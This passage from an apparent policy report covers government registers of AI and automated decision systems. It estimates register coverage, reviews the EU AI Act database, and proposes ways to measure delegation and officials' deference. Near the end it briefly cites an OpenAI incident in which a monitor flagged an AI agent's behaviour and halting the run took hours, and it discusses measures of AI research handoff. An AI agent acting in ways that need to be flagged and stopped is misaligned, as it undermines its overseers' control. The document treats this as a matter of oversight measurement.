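Comparing a register with a second list of the same country's systems can give some idea of what the register is missing. Das and Guha looked for systems that appear both in a national register and in an international catalogue. They found 490 possible pairs by comparing titles, organisations, web addresses, dates and descriptions. After checking these by hand, they accepted 81 and rejected any that were ambiguous. All but one of the 81 came from comparing Public Sector Tech Watch with the registers of Norway,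 France, the Netherlands and the UK.

Biologists use overlaps of this kind to estimate how many animals live in a place where they can't count them all. Suppose a biologist nets 100 fish in a lake, marks them and puts them back. A week later, a second net brings up 50 fish, and 10 of them have marks. Marked fish make up a fifth of the second catch, so the 100 marked fish are probably about a fifth of all the fish in the lake, which gives a total of 500. The method is called capture-recapture, and its simplest formula is:

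estimated total = (size of first list × size of second list) ÷ number on both lists

The table applies this formula to Das and Guha's counts. The estimates in the last column are not theirs.

| Country | Records in the national register | Records in Public Sector Tech Watch | Records in both | Estimated total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Norway | 179 | 65 | 48 | 242 |
| France | 120 | 80 | 17 | 565 |
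| UK | 133 | 135 | 6 | 2,993 |
| Netherlands | 1,507 | 168 | 9 | 28,131 |

If these estimates were right, Norway's register would contain about three quarters of the country's systems, and the Dutch register about 5 percent. The Netherlands Court of Audit also reported 5 percent in 2024, but the match is a coincidence, because the court surveyed only national bodies and the register has grown a good deal since. It is also hard to believe that the Netherlands, which has the longest register in Europe, leaves out the most systems.

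### Why the estimates fail

The formula works only if both lists draw on the same population, and these don't. Das and Guha took only the catalogue records in which AI was the main technology, while the Dutch register includes many ordinary rules. A Dutch tax formula makes the first list longer and so raises the estimate, even though it could never appear in the second. If only a third of the Dutch entries describe AI, the estimate would drop from 28,131 to about 9,400 with the same number of matches.

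The lists must also be independent, meaning that a system's presence in one doesn't change its chance of being in the other. If a catalogue's compilers copy entries from a national register, or if both lists are more likely to include well-known projects, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low. If the compilers instead look for projects that the register has missed, the overlap will be too small and the estimate too high. Copying or a shared bias towards well-known projects could have made Norway's estimate too low, since 73.8 percent of the catalogue's Norwegian records also appear in the national list. These shared records are also not typical, as the catalogue classes 68.8 percent of them as pilots but only 35.3 percent of its other Norwegian records.

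Finally, researchers have to recognise when two entries describe the same system. Das and Guha worked across several languages and had GPT-5 translate documents into English. One list may describe a project as a whole while the other describes each of its three tools. Matches are easy to miss even in a single language. Lorenz, whose proposal for a German register Peljto and colleagues examined, found the same application under different names on several German platforms. Das and Guha accept that they can't tell how many matches they missed.

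Missed matches distort an estimate most when the two lists share few systems. If Das and Guha missed six matches in each country, Norway's estimate would fall from 242 to 215, while the UK's would fall by half, to about 1,500. Chance also has a larger effect when there are few matches. Even if the two Dutch lists met every condition, with only nine matches the true total could plausibly be anywhere between about 15,000 and 60,000.

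Public Sector Tech Watch has 135 British records, but Das and Guha could find only six in the British register. Some of the other 129 may fall outside the register's mandate, for example because a council runs them, and Das and Guha may have missed others. Even so, someone who relied on either list alone would get a very partial view of AI in British government.

The method would be useful if the two lists used the same definition of a system and the same cut-off date. A shared identifier would remove most of the guesswork from matching entries, and an auditor could compile the second list independently of the register. Suppose a country's register lists 300 AI systems in benefit offices. Auditors pick some of these offices at random, search them thoroughly and find 60 systems, 40 of which are in the register. The register then covers about two thirds of the systems, and the total is about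 450. With a third list, such as purchasing records, researchers could also test whether two of the lists tend to contain the same systems.

### The EU's database of high-risk systems

Public bodies in the EU will eventually have to report to one list that uses one definition. Article 71 of the AI Act provides for an EU database of high-risk systems, and the public will be able to read most of the database, according to the European Commission's *Article 71*. The act treats a system as high-risk if it has a listed sensitive use, such as evaluating access to essential public services, or is a safety component of certain regulated products.

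The database should avoid one weakness of the Dutch register, in which a product used by several municipalities can appear as several entries. For most of the listed kinds of system, the European Commission's *Article 49* requires a public authority to register itself, select the system in the database and register its use before using it. The supplier registers the system separately. A high-risk product that forty municipalities bought could therefore appear as one system with forty users. The act's preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 71*, also calls for substantial modifications to be registered, which would help readers follow how systems change.

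Article 49 of the EU AI Act requires a public authority to register its use of a system, but not to report how many decisions involve that system.

The closed section of the EU database, which covers policing, migration, asylum and border control, will hold less information about each system than the public section, and only the Commission and the national authorities that supervise the AI market can see it. A researcher comparing visa triage in Canada and France could read the Canadian impact assessment, if the department had published one, but not the French entry in the database.

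#### Systems the definition leaves out

The AI Act defines AI as a system that infers from its inputs how to produce an output. Peljto and colleagues report a concern that this definition could exclude fixed rules for scoring people or deciding eligibility. The boundary is unclear, and the Commission concedes in its guidelines that "no automatic determination or exhaustive lists" are possible. The amended act includes expert systems in a new list of AI types for the bodies that test products. Robodebt's averaging would almost certainly fall outside the definition. Avola, the Dutch welfare tool, might or might not meet it, because it resembles an expert system but applies rules that people wrote.

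Decision support may also fall outside the high-risk category. A system with a listed use is exempt if it meets certain conditions and poses no significant risk of harm, and Brojka expected this exemption to cover preparatory work. The Commission proposed ending suppliers' duty to register the systems they exempt this way. Industry largely welcomed the idea, while civil society groups and some legislators feared a loophole, according to IAPP's *A view from Brussels*. Legislators kept the duty in the final text but shortened the registration form.

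This was the better outcome for measurement, but only suppliers have to register exempted systems. Public authorities have to register their use of a system only if it is high-risk. The database might therefore list a tool that ranks benefit claims for caseworkers without showing that any benefits office uses it.

The Dutch register roughly indicates how much the EU database will omit. If the Netherlands closed its register and relied on the EU's, readers could lose every entry except the high-risk ones, which numbered only 41 in June 2026.

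#### A duty without a database

Most of the act was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Shortly before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the main rules on high-risk systems because technical standards and national supervisors were not ready.

| Date | What applies |
| --- | --- |
| 2 August 2026 | The duty to register, at least formally |
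| Second half of 2027 | The Commission is expected to open the database |
| 2 December 2027 | The main rules for listed uses, such as access to public services |
| 2 August 2028 | The main rules for AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | The deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The first two rows conflict. The amendments did not postpone Article 49, so the duty to register still formally applied from August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including business registration requirement for Annex III high-risk AI systems*. But *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards* (Henning, 2026) reports that the Commission is not expected to have a database ready until at least mid-2027. Legislators also postponed the article that determines which systems are high-risk. A benefits office that wanted to comply in December 2026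 would therefore have nowhere to register and no binding test of whether it had to.

The last row will matter most to anyone studying trends. Most systems already in service when the rules start will have to comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Many offices will presumably wait until then, so the database could grow sharply that summer as they register systems that have been running for years. The Dutch register grew this way before its deadline in December 2025.

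### How few governments have to disclose anything

Most countries don't require their governments to disclose the AI systems they use. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) assessed 135 countries on policies adopted or in force between November 2023 and September 2025. Only 18 percent, or about 24 countries, had such a requirement, the weakest result for any policy examined. But 58 percent had some policy on the transparency of AI in general, which means many governments have set expectations for AI developers that they don't apply to their own offices.

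Adams and colleagues also found credible evidence that 35 governments, more than the number with a duty to disclose, had used AI in ways that pose unacceptable risks. More than half of them involved mass biometric surveillance.

Even the 18 percent may be too high. Adams and colleagues give the Netherlands as one of three notable examples, citing its Open Government Act and describing the register as a way of implementing the act. But the act gives people access to government information in general and does not make registration compulsory. Colombia, another of the three, has a more specific rule, a September 2025 directive that requires public bodies to publish at least each system's purpose, the data it uses and who developed it.

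The OECD's figures for richer countries are only a little better. In its survey covering 2023 and 2024, 35 of 36 member countries used AI somewhere in government. Eleven had a law or standard on algorithmic transparency, and six of them also had an open register: Canada, Estonia, France, South Korea, the Netherlands and the UK. The other 25 had neither. The survey doesn't include Germany or the United States, which has the largest inventory.

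Many governments lack a complete list even for their own use, so they can't publish one. The OECD found that only Australia, Canada and Estonia required agencies to report their uses of AI to a central list, while another ten countries had a list that agencies could contribute to voluntarily. Of the 36 countries, 15 used generative AI to write reports or summaries that inform decisions, and 13 used it to help draft policy documents. Even the best registers tend to miss these uses.

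### The five questions for four national registers

The Dutch, Canadian, British and American governments are therefore among the few that disclose much at all. The table compares their registers.

| Question | Netherlands | Canada | UK | US |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which decisions does it cover? | Any algorithm, including fixed rules, in public bodies that choose to take part | AI in 42 institutions, with separate impact assessments for administrative decisions | Tools in central government that influence decisions with public effect or deal with the public | AI in civilian agencies, excluding fixed rules and most research |
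| How many decisions are there? | No field | No field | A field for frequency and scale, with no standard unit | No field |
| What does the system do? | Free text | Free text | A field for the tool's place in the decision process | Free text on outputs, and a type of AI from a list |
| What does the human do? | Described in some entries | The impact assessment shows whether a person must make the final decision | Fields for human review, training and appeals | Questions on training, fail-safes and appeals, for deployed high-impact uses only |
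| Can anyone follow change? | Date of last change, but earlier versions are not public | One edition so far, plus assessments that departments must update | Archived versions, and retired tools stay listed | Annual files and start dates, but unreliable identifiers |

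## Extending registers to count delegated decisions

The national registers contain too few case counts to calculate a delegation share. Some governments do publish a similar figure elsewhere, often because an auditor or a member of parliament asked for it.

### Shares that governments already publish

Sweden has unusually full figures. For its report *Automated decision-making in public administration* (2020), the Swedish National Audit Office asked agencies how many decisions they made about private individuals and companies. The 13 agencies that answered made 148 million in 2019. Computers made 121 million of these, or 82 percent, without an official looking at the case, and none of the 148 million decisions used AI.

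Only 137 million of the decisions in the same survey belonged to processes with any automation, and computers made 88 percent of those. The audit office's (Riksrevisionen's) full Swedish report also gives an average automation rate of 69 percent for the agencies' 112 automated processes. Rates varied from under 20 percent in several processes to 100 percent in others, and the average presumably gives small and large processes the same weight. The auditors took the 69 percent to mean that officials decide nearly a third of all cases, but by their own totals, officials decided at most 12 percent of the cases in these processes. The auditors confused the average process with the average case, and readers of a register probably will too.

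German tax authorities calculate an *Autofallquote*, the share of cases that software completes without an official. Berlin's city government reported its figures in an answer to a member of the city's parliament (Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin, *Wie holen wir die mehr als 800 Millionen Euro echte Steuerschulden rein?*, 2025). The state of Baden-Württemberg includes the rate in its yearly summary of the tax offices' work (Finanzministerium Baden-Württemberg, *Leistungsbilanz 2024*, 2025) and later gave its parliament a figure for 2025.

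| Decisions | Earlier automated share | Later automated share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parental benefit, Sweden | 28% (2014) | 56% (2019) |
| Income tax, Sweden | 86.9% (2015) | 89.7% (2019) |
| Income tax, Berlin | 4.35% (2016) | 25.34% (2024) |
| Income tax, Baden-Württemberg | 12.61% (2022) | 18% (2025) |

These shares are much better evidence of delegation than a count of register entries, because each refers to one kind of decision and readers can follow it over several years. Comparisons between offices still need care. In 2024 the share in Berlin's district tax offices ranged from about 20 percent in Zehlendorf to 33 percent in Marzahn-Hellersdorf. The offices introduce the same software at about the same time, so the gap probably comes from differences in the returns they receive.

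A rising automated share can also mean either that software has replaced some of the officials' work or that it has taken on part of the growth in cases. In Sweden, parents' claims rose from 2.6 million in 2014 to 3.3 million in 2019, while the number that involved an official fell from about 1.9 million to about 1.5 million. The number of caseworkers fell by 19 percent. In Baden-Württemberg, the tax offices completed 4.1 million income tax cases in 2022 and 4.7 million in 2024. If the published rates apply to those totals, the number of cases that involved an official rose from about 3.6 million to 3.9 million.

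#### Automated, but not by AI

Members of Baden-Württemberg's state parliament understood the finance minister to have said that AI systems were processing 18 percent of the state's tax returns, and asked on what legal basis. The ministry replied, in the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg's *Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz in der Steuerverwaltung* (2026), that AI processed none of them. It said a risk management system had found no reason for an official to look at those cases, and that the tax offices used AI only for research, managing knowledge, and summarising or translating public information.

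The share of decisions delegated to AI was therefore zero in this case, although nearly a fifth of taxpayers dealt only with a machine. A register would need to publish both figures to avoid misleading people about either AI or automation.

Labeling a decision "automated" or not can leave out much of what officials do, as the Swedish parental benefit system shows. The software can approve a claim but can't refuse one, even in part, so it makes 56 percent of all decisions but none of the refusals. When it passes a claim to an official, the official carries out only the steps it specifies and isn't supposed to review the whole claim. The remaining 44 percent therefore includes decisions that no official worked through from the beginning.

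### What an extended record would contain

A researcher can follow a system over time only if its identifier never changes, which is why Das and colleagues recommended permanent identifiers for the US inventory. The register also has to keep old versions, as Lorenz's bitemporal records would. Suppose an agency lets a tool decide cases alone from 1 March but doesn't report the change until 1 June. If the register records both dates, a researcher can date the delegation to March and see that the public description was out of date for three months.

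Lorenz would include only systems that are or have been in operation. This would keep retired systems in the register and exclude planned ones, which make up a large part of the American and Canadian totals.

Case counts are harder to fit into a register, because its records describe systems rather than cases. A benefit claim might pass through one tool that sorts it, another that summarises the evidence and a third that recommends an outcome. Adding up the three tools' case counts would count the claim three times. Decisions that people make without any system would not appear. In Sweden there were about 11 million decisions in processes with no automation, and the auditors learned of them only because they asked. The agencies don't normally compile these totals, so they had to estimate them.

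An extended register would therefore need a page for each type of decision as well as a record for each system. The page would show the number of decisions in the past year, including those that people made without an automated system, with approvals and refusals counted separately. It would also list the systems involved and how many cases each one was used in.

#### Type of system and role of the official

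To avoid the confusion in Baden-Württemberg, the page would have to show what kind of software was involved. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) proposes five types: hand-coded, glass-box, black-box, general-purpose and agentic. People write the rules of a hand-coded system. Glass-box and black-box systems learn from data, and differ in whether people can follow how they reach a result. General-purpose systems include large language models, and agentic systems can also act on their own. The differences between the types matter for values such as explaining a decision or holding someone responsible for it.

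Earlier schemes classified systems by whether they suggest, take over part of, or replace a human judgment. Rystrøm and colleagues object that a system that "suggests" could produce a single risk score or several paragraphs of text. This is a good reason to record the type of system, but registers still need to record its role in the decision. A hand-coded rule and a language model can both decide a claim without a human, and a measure of delegation has to count both.

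For the role, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, offer a scale based on what is left for the user to do:

1. An *operator* plans and directs the work, and the AI helps on request.
2. A *collaborator* shares the planning and the work with the AI, and can take over at any time.
3. A *consultant* gives feedback and preferences while the AI plans and carries out the work.
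4. An *approver* signs off on what the AI proposes.
5. An *observer* watches.

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice separate from capability. An agency could replace a weak model with a stronger one and still keep the official as an operator, or give a simple tool full control of a simple task. This distinction suits a register because an agency can report its design choice without evaluating the model.

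The scale needs some changes for administrative decisions. It has no level for work done without AI, so the register would have to add one. It also describes only the relationship between a user and an agent, so it leaves out software that chooses which files an official sees. An official may be an operator for the 200 files the software passes on and have no role in the 800 it holds back, so the register needs a separate entry for case selection. Finally, the register has to record the official's role separately for each type of decision and outcome, since a Swedish official's role in approving a parental benefit claim differs from the role in refusing one.

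*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report for the safety organisation Apollo Research, describes six levels of automation for AI research, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. The AI company Anthropic has already published shares on a graded scale. It reported that its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development work, up from less than 1 percent six months earlier. At that level, the AI completes most of a task and people supervise, correct and approve. Pistillo and colleagues warn that such a total can hide whole lines of research in which AI leads every task, so they want the levels reported for each kind of task. A ministry's moderate average could likewise hide one benefit whose decisions no official looks at.

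#### An example

The remaining fields concern how officials use the output. The Canadian proposals of 2024 would have departments document every override, and Boudreaux wants to track overrides and the time people have to decide. The table shows an invented agency's page for one type of decision. The last row records a test that the agency would have to run.

| Field | Entry for benefit claims |
| --- | --- |
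| Change in force from | 1 March |
| Date reported | 1 June |
| Decisions in the past year | 200,000 (150,000 approvals and 50,000 refusals) |
| Decided without an official | 0 |
| Type of system | Black-box |
| Official's role | Approver |
| Override rate | 2% |
| Median time an official spends on a claim | 4 minutes |
| Claims decided without seeing the recommendation | 2,000, of which 10% differed from it |

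### One agency, several delegation shares

The invented agency makes two other types of decision. It renews 1,000,000 permits a year by computer, and its officials revoke 500 professional licences without AI. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the renewal system counts as AI.

The computer makes 1,000,000 of the agency's 1,200,500 decisions, so by number the agency has delegated 83 percent of them. Most people would find this figure odd because it counts renewing a permit, which is usually a formality, the same as refusing a benefit, which can leave a family without money, or revoking a licence, which can end a career. The agency could instead weight each type of decision. In this example, a benefit claim counts as much as 20 renewals, and a revocation as much as 200 renewals.

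| Type of decision | Number a year | Weight | Number × weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Permit renewals | 1,000,000 | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| Benefit claims | 200,000 | 20 | 4,000,000 |
| Licence revocations | 500 | 200 | 100,000 |
| **Total** | **1,200,500** | | **5,100,000** |

The renewals now make up only 20 percent of the total. But officials follow the AI's recommendation in 98 percent of benefit claims. If those 196,000 claims also count as delegated, the weighted share rises to 96 percent.

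The weights are open to argument. Someone who thinks ending a career is as serious as 500 benefit claims would give a revocation a weight of 10,000. The next table includes that weight.

| What counts as delegated | By number | Weights 1, 20 and 200 | Weights 1, 20 and 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decisions the system makes alone | 83% | 20% | 10% |
| Those, plus claims where the official followed the AI | 99.6% | 96% | 49% |

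The agency's work is identical in all six cells, yet its critics could quote 99.6 percent and its minister 10 percent, and both figures would be correctly calculated. RAND's measure of decisive coalitions would support the minister's position on the claims, since officials can still settle every one.

The broadest definition, which also counts recommendations that officials follow, is bad at detecting change. Suppose the agency decides next year that the AI may settle half the benefit claims alone, so that officials no longer sign the decisions for a hundred thousand claimants. The weighted share of decisions the system makes alone would jump from 20 to 59 percent, but the share that includes followed recommendations would rise only from 96 to 97 percent, because it was already close to its maximum. Pistillo and colleagues make the same complaint about measures of AI research, such as the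 share of code that AI writes, which have reached their ceiling or soon will.

A register should therefore publish the counts for each type of decision and each role, and let anyone who wants a total choose their own weights. If a government wants official weights, it should set them before it sees the results and keep them the same every year, so that a change in the total comes from a change in the agency.

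### Why agreement doesn't prove deference

Officials at the invented agency override the AI in 2 percent of benefit claims, or 4,000 a year. A rate this low could mean that they approve recommendations without checking them, or that the recommendations are usually right. A high rate isn't reassuring either, because the recommendations may simply be poor.

To find out why officials agree with the system, the agency has to learn what they would have decided without its recommendation. It can do this by choosing claims at random, hiding the recommendation until the official has decided, and then comparing the recommendation with the decision. The claims must be chosen at random because supervisors might pick easy ones.

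Suppose the agency does this for 2,000 claims and the officials differ from the system in 200 of them, or 10 percent. With a sample of that size, the true rate is probably between about 9 and 11 percent. Across all 200,000 claims, officials working alone would have differed from the system about 20,000 times, but they override it only 4,000 times. So in at least 16,000 claims a year, four fifths of those disagreements, officials accept a recommendation they would not have reached on their own.

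This is good evidence that the AI changes outcomes, but not that officials defer to it blindly. Some may be learning from it. An official might have missed a payslip on page 40 that the recommendation cites, and would then be right to change their mind about the claim.

The agency could distinguish learning from deference by giving the 200 disputed files to experienced reviewers, with plenty of time and no indication of which answer came from the system. If the reviewers side with the system almost every time, officials are mostly right to follow it. If they side with the official in half the cases, the system is wrong in about 10,000 claims a year that an unaided official would have got right. Officials override only 4,000 recommendations in total, so at least 6,000 of those claims end with the wrong result.

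Part of the 10 percent may also be ordinary inconsistency between officials. The Social Security judges in Coglianese's example differed widely even though they applied the same law. The agency can check for this by giving some of the sampled files to two officials separately. If they disagree with each other nearly as often as they disagree with the system, the AI may mainly be making decisions more uniform. That is still delegation, because the system supplies the standard, but claimants might reasonably prefer it.

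The blind sample also allows a better definition of a delegated claim than the two in the table. The agency could count only the roughly 16,000 claims in which the AI changed the result, rather than all 196,000 in which the official followed the AI. This would lower the weighted share from 96 percent to 26 percent. The drawback is that if caseworkers came to make the same judgments as the system after years of working with it, they would agree with it even on files where they couldn't see the recommendation, and the measured share would fall towards the 20 percent for renewals.

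Hiding the output is practical in at least some offices. DWP already keeps employees from knowing that its fraud model referred a request for an advance. An agency could check fully automated decisions the same way, by holding some back before issuing them and asking officials to decide those cases without seeing the system's output. The Swedish National Audit Office found that agencies checked whether such decisions were correct only to a limited extent.

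### Testing officials during real work

A blind sample works only if officials behave normally, but they know when a recommendation is missing and may take more care. An experiment that secretly randomises the advice, like the one by Herdagdelen and colleagues, avoids this problem.

A benefits office couldn't run such an experiment on real claims, because it would be deciding some people's income at random. It could instead insert deliberate mistakes and see whether officials catch them. Pistillo and colleagues propose that AI companies do this for the decisions they have promised to leave to people, such as whether to release a model. The companies would measure how often staff override flawed proposals that testers had planted among the real ones.

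Some regulators already test people in this way. The Transportation Security Administration, which screens passengers at US airports, projects images of weapons onto the live X-ray feed and measures how often its officers notice them. Clinical laboratories in the US must process test samples alongside those from real patients, without being told the expected results, and face sanctions if they refuse.

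In the benefits office, a supervisor might plant 300 wrong recommendations over a year and correct any that officials missed before the decisions went out. If officials caught 120, the detection rate would be 40 percent. That would match the rate in the blind sample, in which the system was wrong about 10,000 times and officials overrode it in 4,000 of those cases. If the two methods produced very different rates, the planted mistakes might be easier or harder to spot than real ones.

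Pistillo and colleagues expect such tests to make people look more vigilant than they are, because reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test. A low detection rate is therefore more informative than a high one. The tests can also damage trust, since officials may resent managers who plant traps in their work. An agency could reduce this resentment by publishing only office-wide results and keeping them out of staff appraisals.

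#### What review time adds

Review time is easier to collect, because case management software usually records when someone opens and closes a file. On its own it is ambiguous, since four minutes may be plenty for a simple claim and a file can stay open while nobody is reading it. Comparing it with the blind sample makes it useful. If officials need 25 minutes for a claim when they can't see the recommendation and four when they can, they are probably doing less of the assessment themselves.

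For mistakes that get through, the time to correction also matters. Pistillo and colleagues divide it into the delay before a monitoring system flags a problem, the delay before a person looks at it, and the delay before someone fixes it. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, the monitor flagged an AI agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but stopping the run took another two and a half hours. For a benefits office, the equivalent is the time from a wrong refusal to the corrected payment. If a software fault produced thousands of wrong refusals in a week, this delay would lengthen sharply, even if each official worked as carefully as before.

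### Costs, gaming and secrecy

Public bodies already complain about the work that registers create, and these fields would add to it. Even without case numbers, Lorenz's proposal has 30 fields, although one of its secondary goals is to keep the administrative burden low.

The evidence on how much work counting takes is mixed. Berlin's finance department answered the question about automated tax cases in about two weeks, with nine years of figures for each of 17 offices. The Swedish Tax Agency doesn't regularly track its automated share but produced it when the auditors asked. But Berlin hasn't introduced a software module for analysing this rate because, according to its answer, it lacks staff and has more urgent work. Counting takes little work where software already handles the cases, and agencies could drop less useful register fields to make room for it.

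Blind samples take more staff time, but the amount is modest for an agency that handles 200,000 claims. If a recommendation normally saves an official 20 minutes, deciding a sample of 2,000 claims without it takes about 670 extra hours, well under half of one person's working year. The method works badly for rare decisions because the samples are small. In a sample of 100, a disagreement rate of 10 percent would have a margin of error of about six percentage points either way. If the agency introduced AI for its 500 licence revocations, it would do better to have a second person review every case.

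Gaming is a more serious problem, because an agency can often lower its delegation share without changing anything important. Suppose the invented agency's minister dislikes the headline that computers make 83 percent of its decisions. The agency hires someone to click "approve" on every permit renewal, and the share of decisions the system makes alone falls from 83 percent to zero. At three seconds a click, a million renewals take about 830 hours, roughly half a working year.

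Only the fields on human behaviour would expose this, because the new employee would have a review time of three seconds and an override rate close to zero. An agency that reported the role as "approver" but left those fields blank should have to explain why. Peljto and colleagues cite a recommendation, from a survey of 34 registers in the EU, that public bodies justify missing information instead of leaving a field empty.

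Outside checks would also help. American agencies moved systems out of the high-impact category with little explanation, and they would be similarly tempted to understate levels of autonomy. Feng and colleagues suggest that an independent body issue "autonomy certificates" describing how an AI agent behaves. They designed these for developers, but an audit office could use the same idea to check whether an official described as a collaborator shares the work.

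Some figures could help people cheat, which was DWP's reason for withholding the scale of its fraud model. The risk is greatest for detailed and recent figures. A fraudster could learn little about any one claim from rounded totals for the previous year, but these would be enough to track a trend.

If even a rounded total is too sensitive to publish, an agency could report it confidentially. Lorenz's form already separates public fields from internal ones. Pistillo and colleagues recommend that AI companies report some information directly to government and that independent examiners check it. But secrecy can remove most of the value of such reporting. They note that in the most extensive independent assessment of an AI company so far, most of the decisive evidence was redacted. A parliamentary committee that received the police's delegation figures would need the right to publish at least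 whether the figures had gone up or down.

### The case for and against a single index

A newspaper or a parliament would find a single number for each government much easier to follow than all these fields. In a related field, *The AI Power Disparity Index*, by Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, proposes an index of how much power different groups, such as technology companies and the public, have over AI. It argues that a simple measure can change what governments pay attention to, as the Human Development Index did by directing attention beyond income and economic growth. An index can also show trends and reveal which areas are lagging.

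Drawing on a handbook by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Kim and colleagues also report that a badly built index can mislead, encourage simplistic conclusions and hide failures. The handbook's ten steps for building an index include choosing the weights, testing how much they affect the result, and going back to the underlying data to see what drives it.

The invented agency would fail the test of its weights because the share of decisions its system makes alone was 83, 20 or 10 percent, depending on the weights used. Weighting can still be useful. Kim and colleagues recommend settling the design of their index by the Delphi method, in which experts answer a series of surveys anonymously and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. Claimants, caseworkers and judges could use this method to judge how many permit renewals should count as much as one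 refused benefit. If they disagreed, the spread of their answers would show how wide a range to publish.

An index could also give people false reassurance. Cath and Jansen called the early city registers "ethics theater", and a falling number reported to one decimal place would be even more convincing as theater. A government could automate police work, which the index excludes for security reasons, and assign more officials to permit renewals, all without its index rising. Pistillo and colleagues conclude that no single measure can reliably capture how far an AI company has handed over its research, and they propose a set of measures. Governments could do the same with a half-page table showing the number of decisions in each role, the override rate and the result of the latest blind sample. They would find it much harder to improve all of these figures at once through cosmetic changes.

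Even that table would cover only countable decisions, so it would leave out AI used to make policy, as when Albania uses it to translate and draft laws. If a language model drafted a new definition of who qualifies for the benefit, the hypothetical agency would still report 200,000 claims, each signed by an official.
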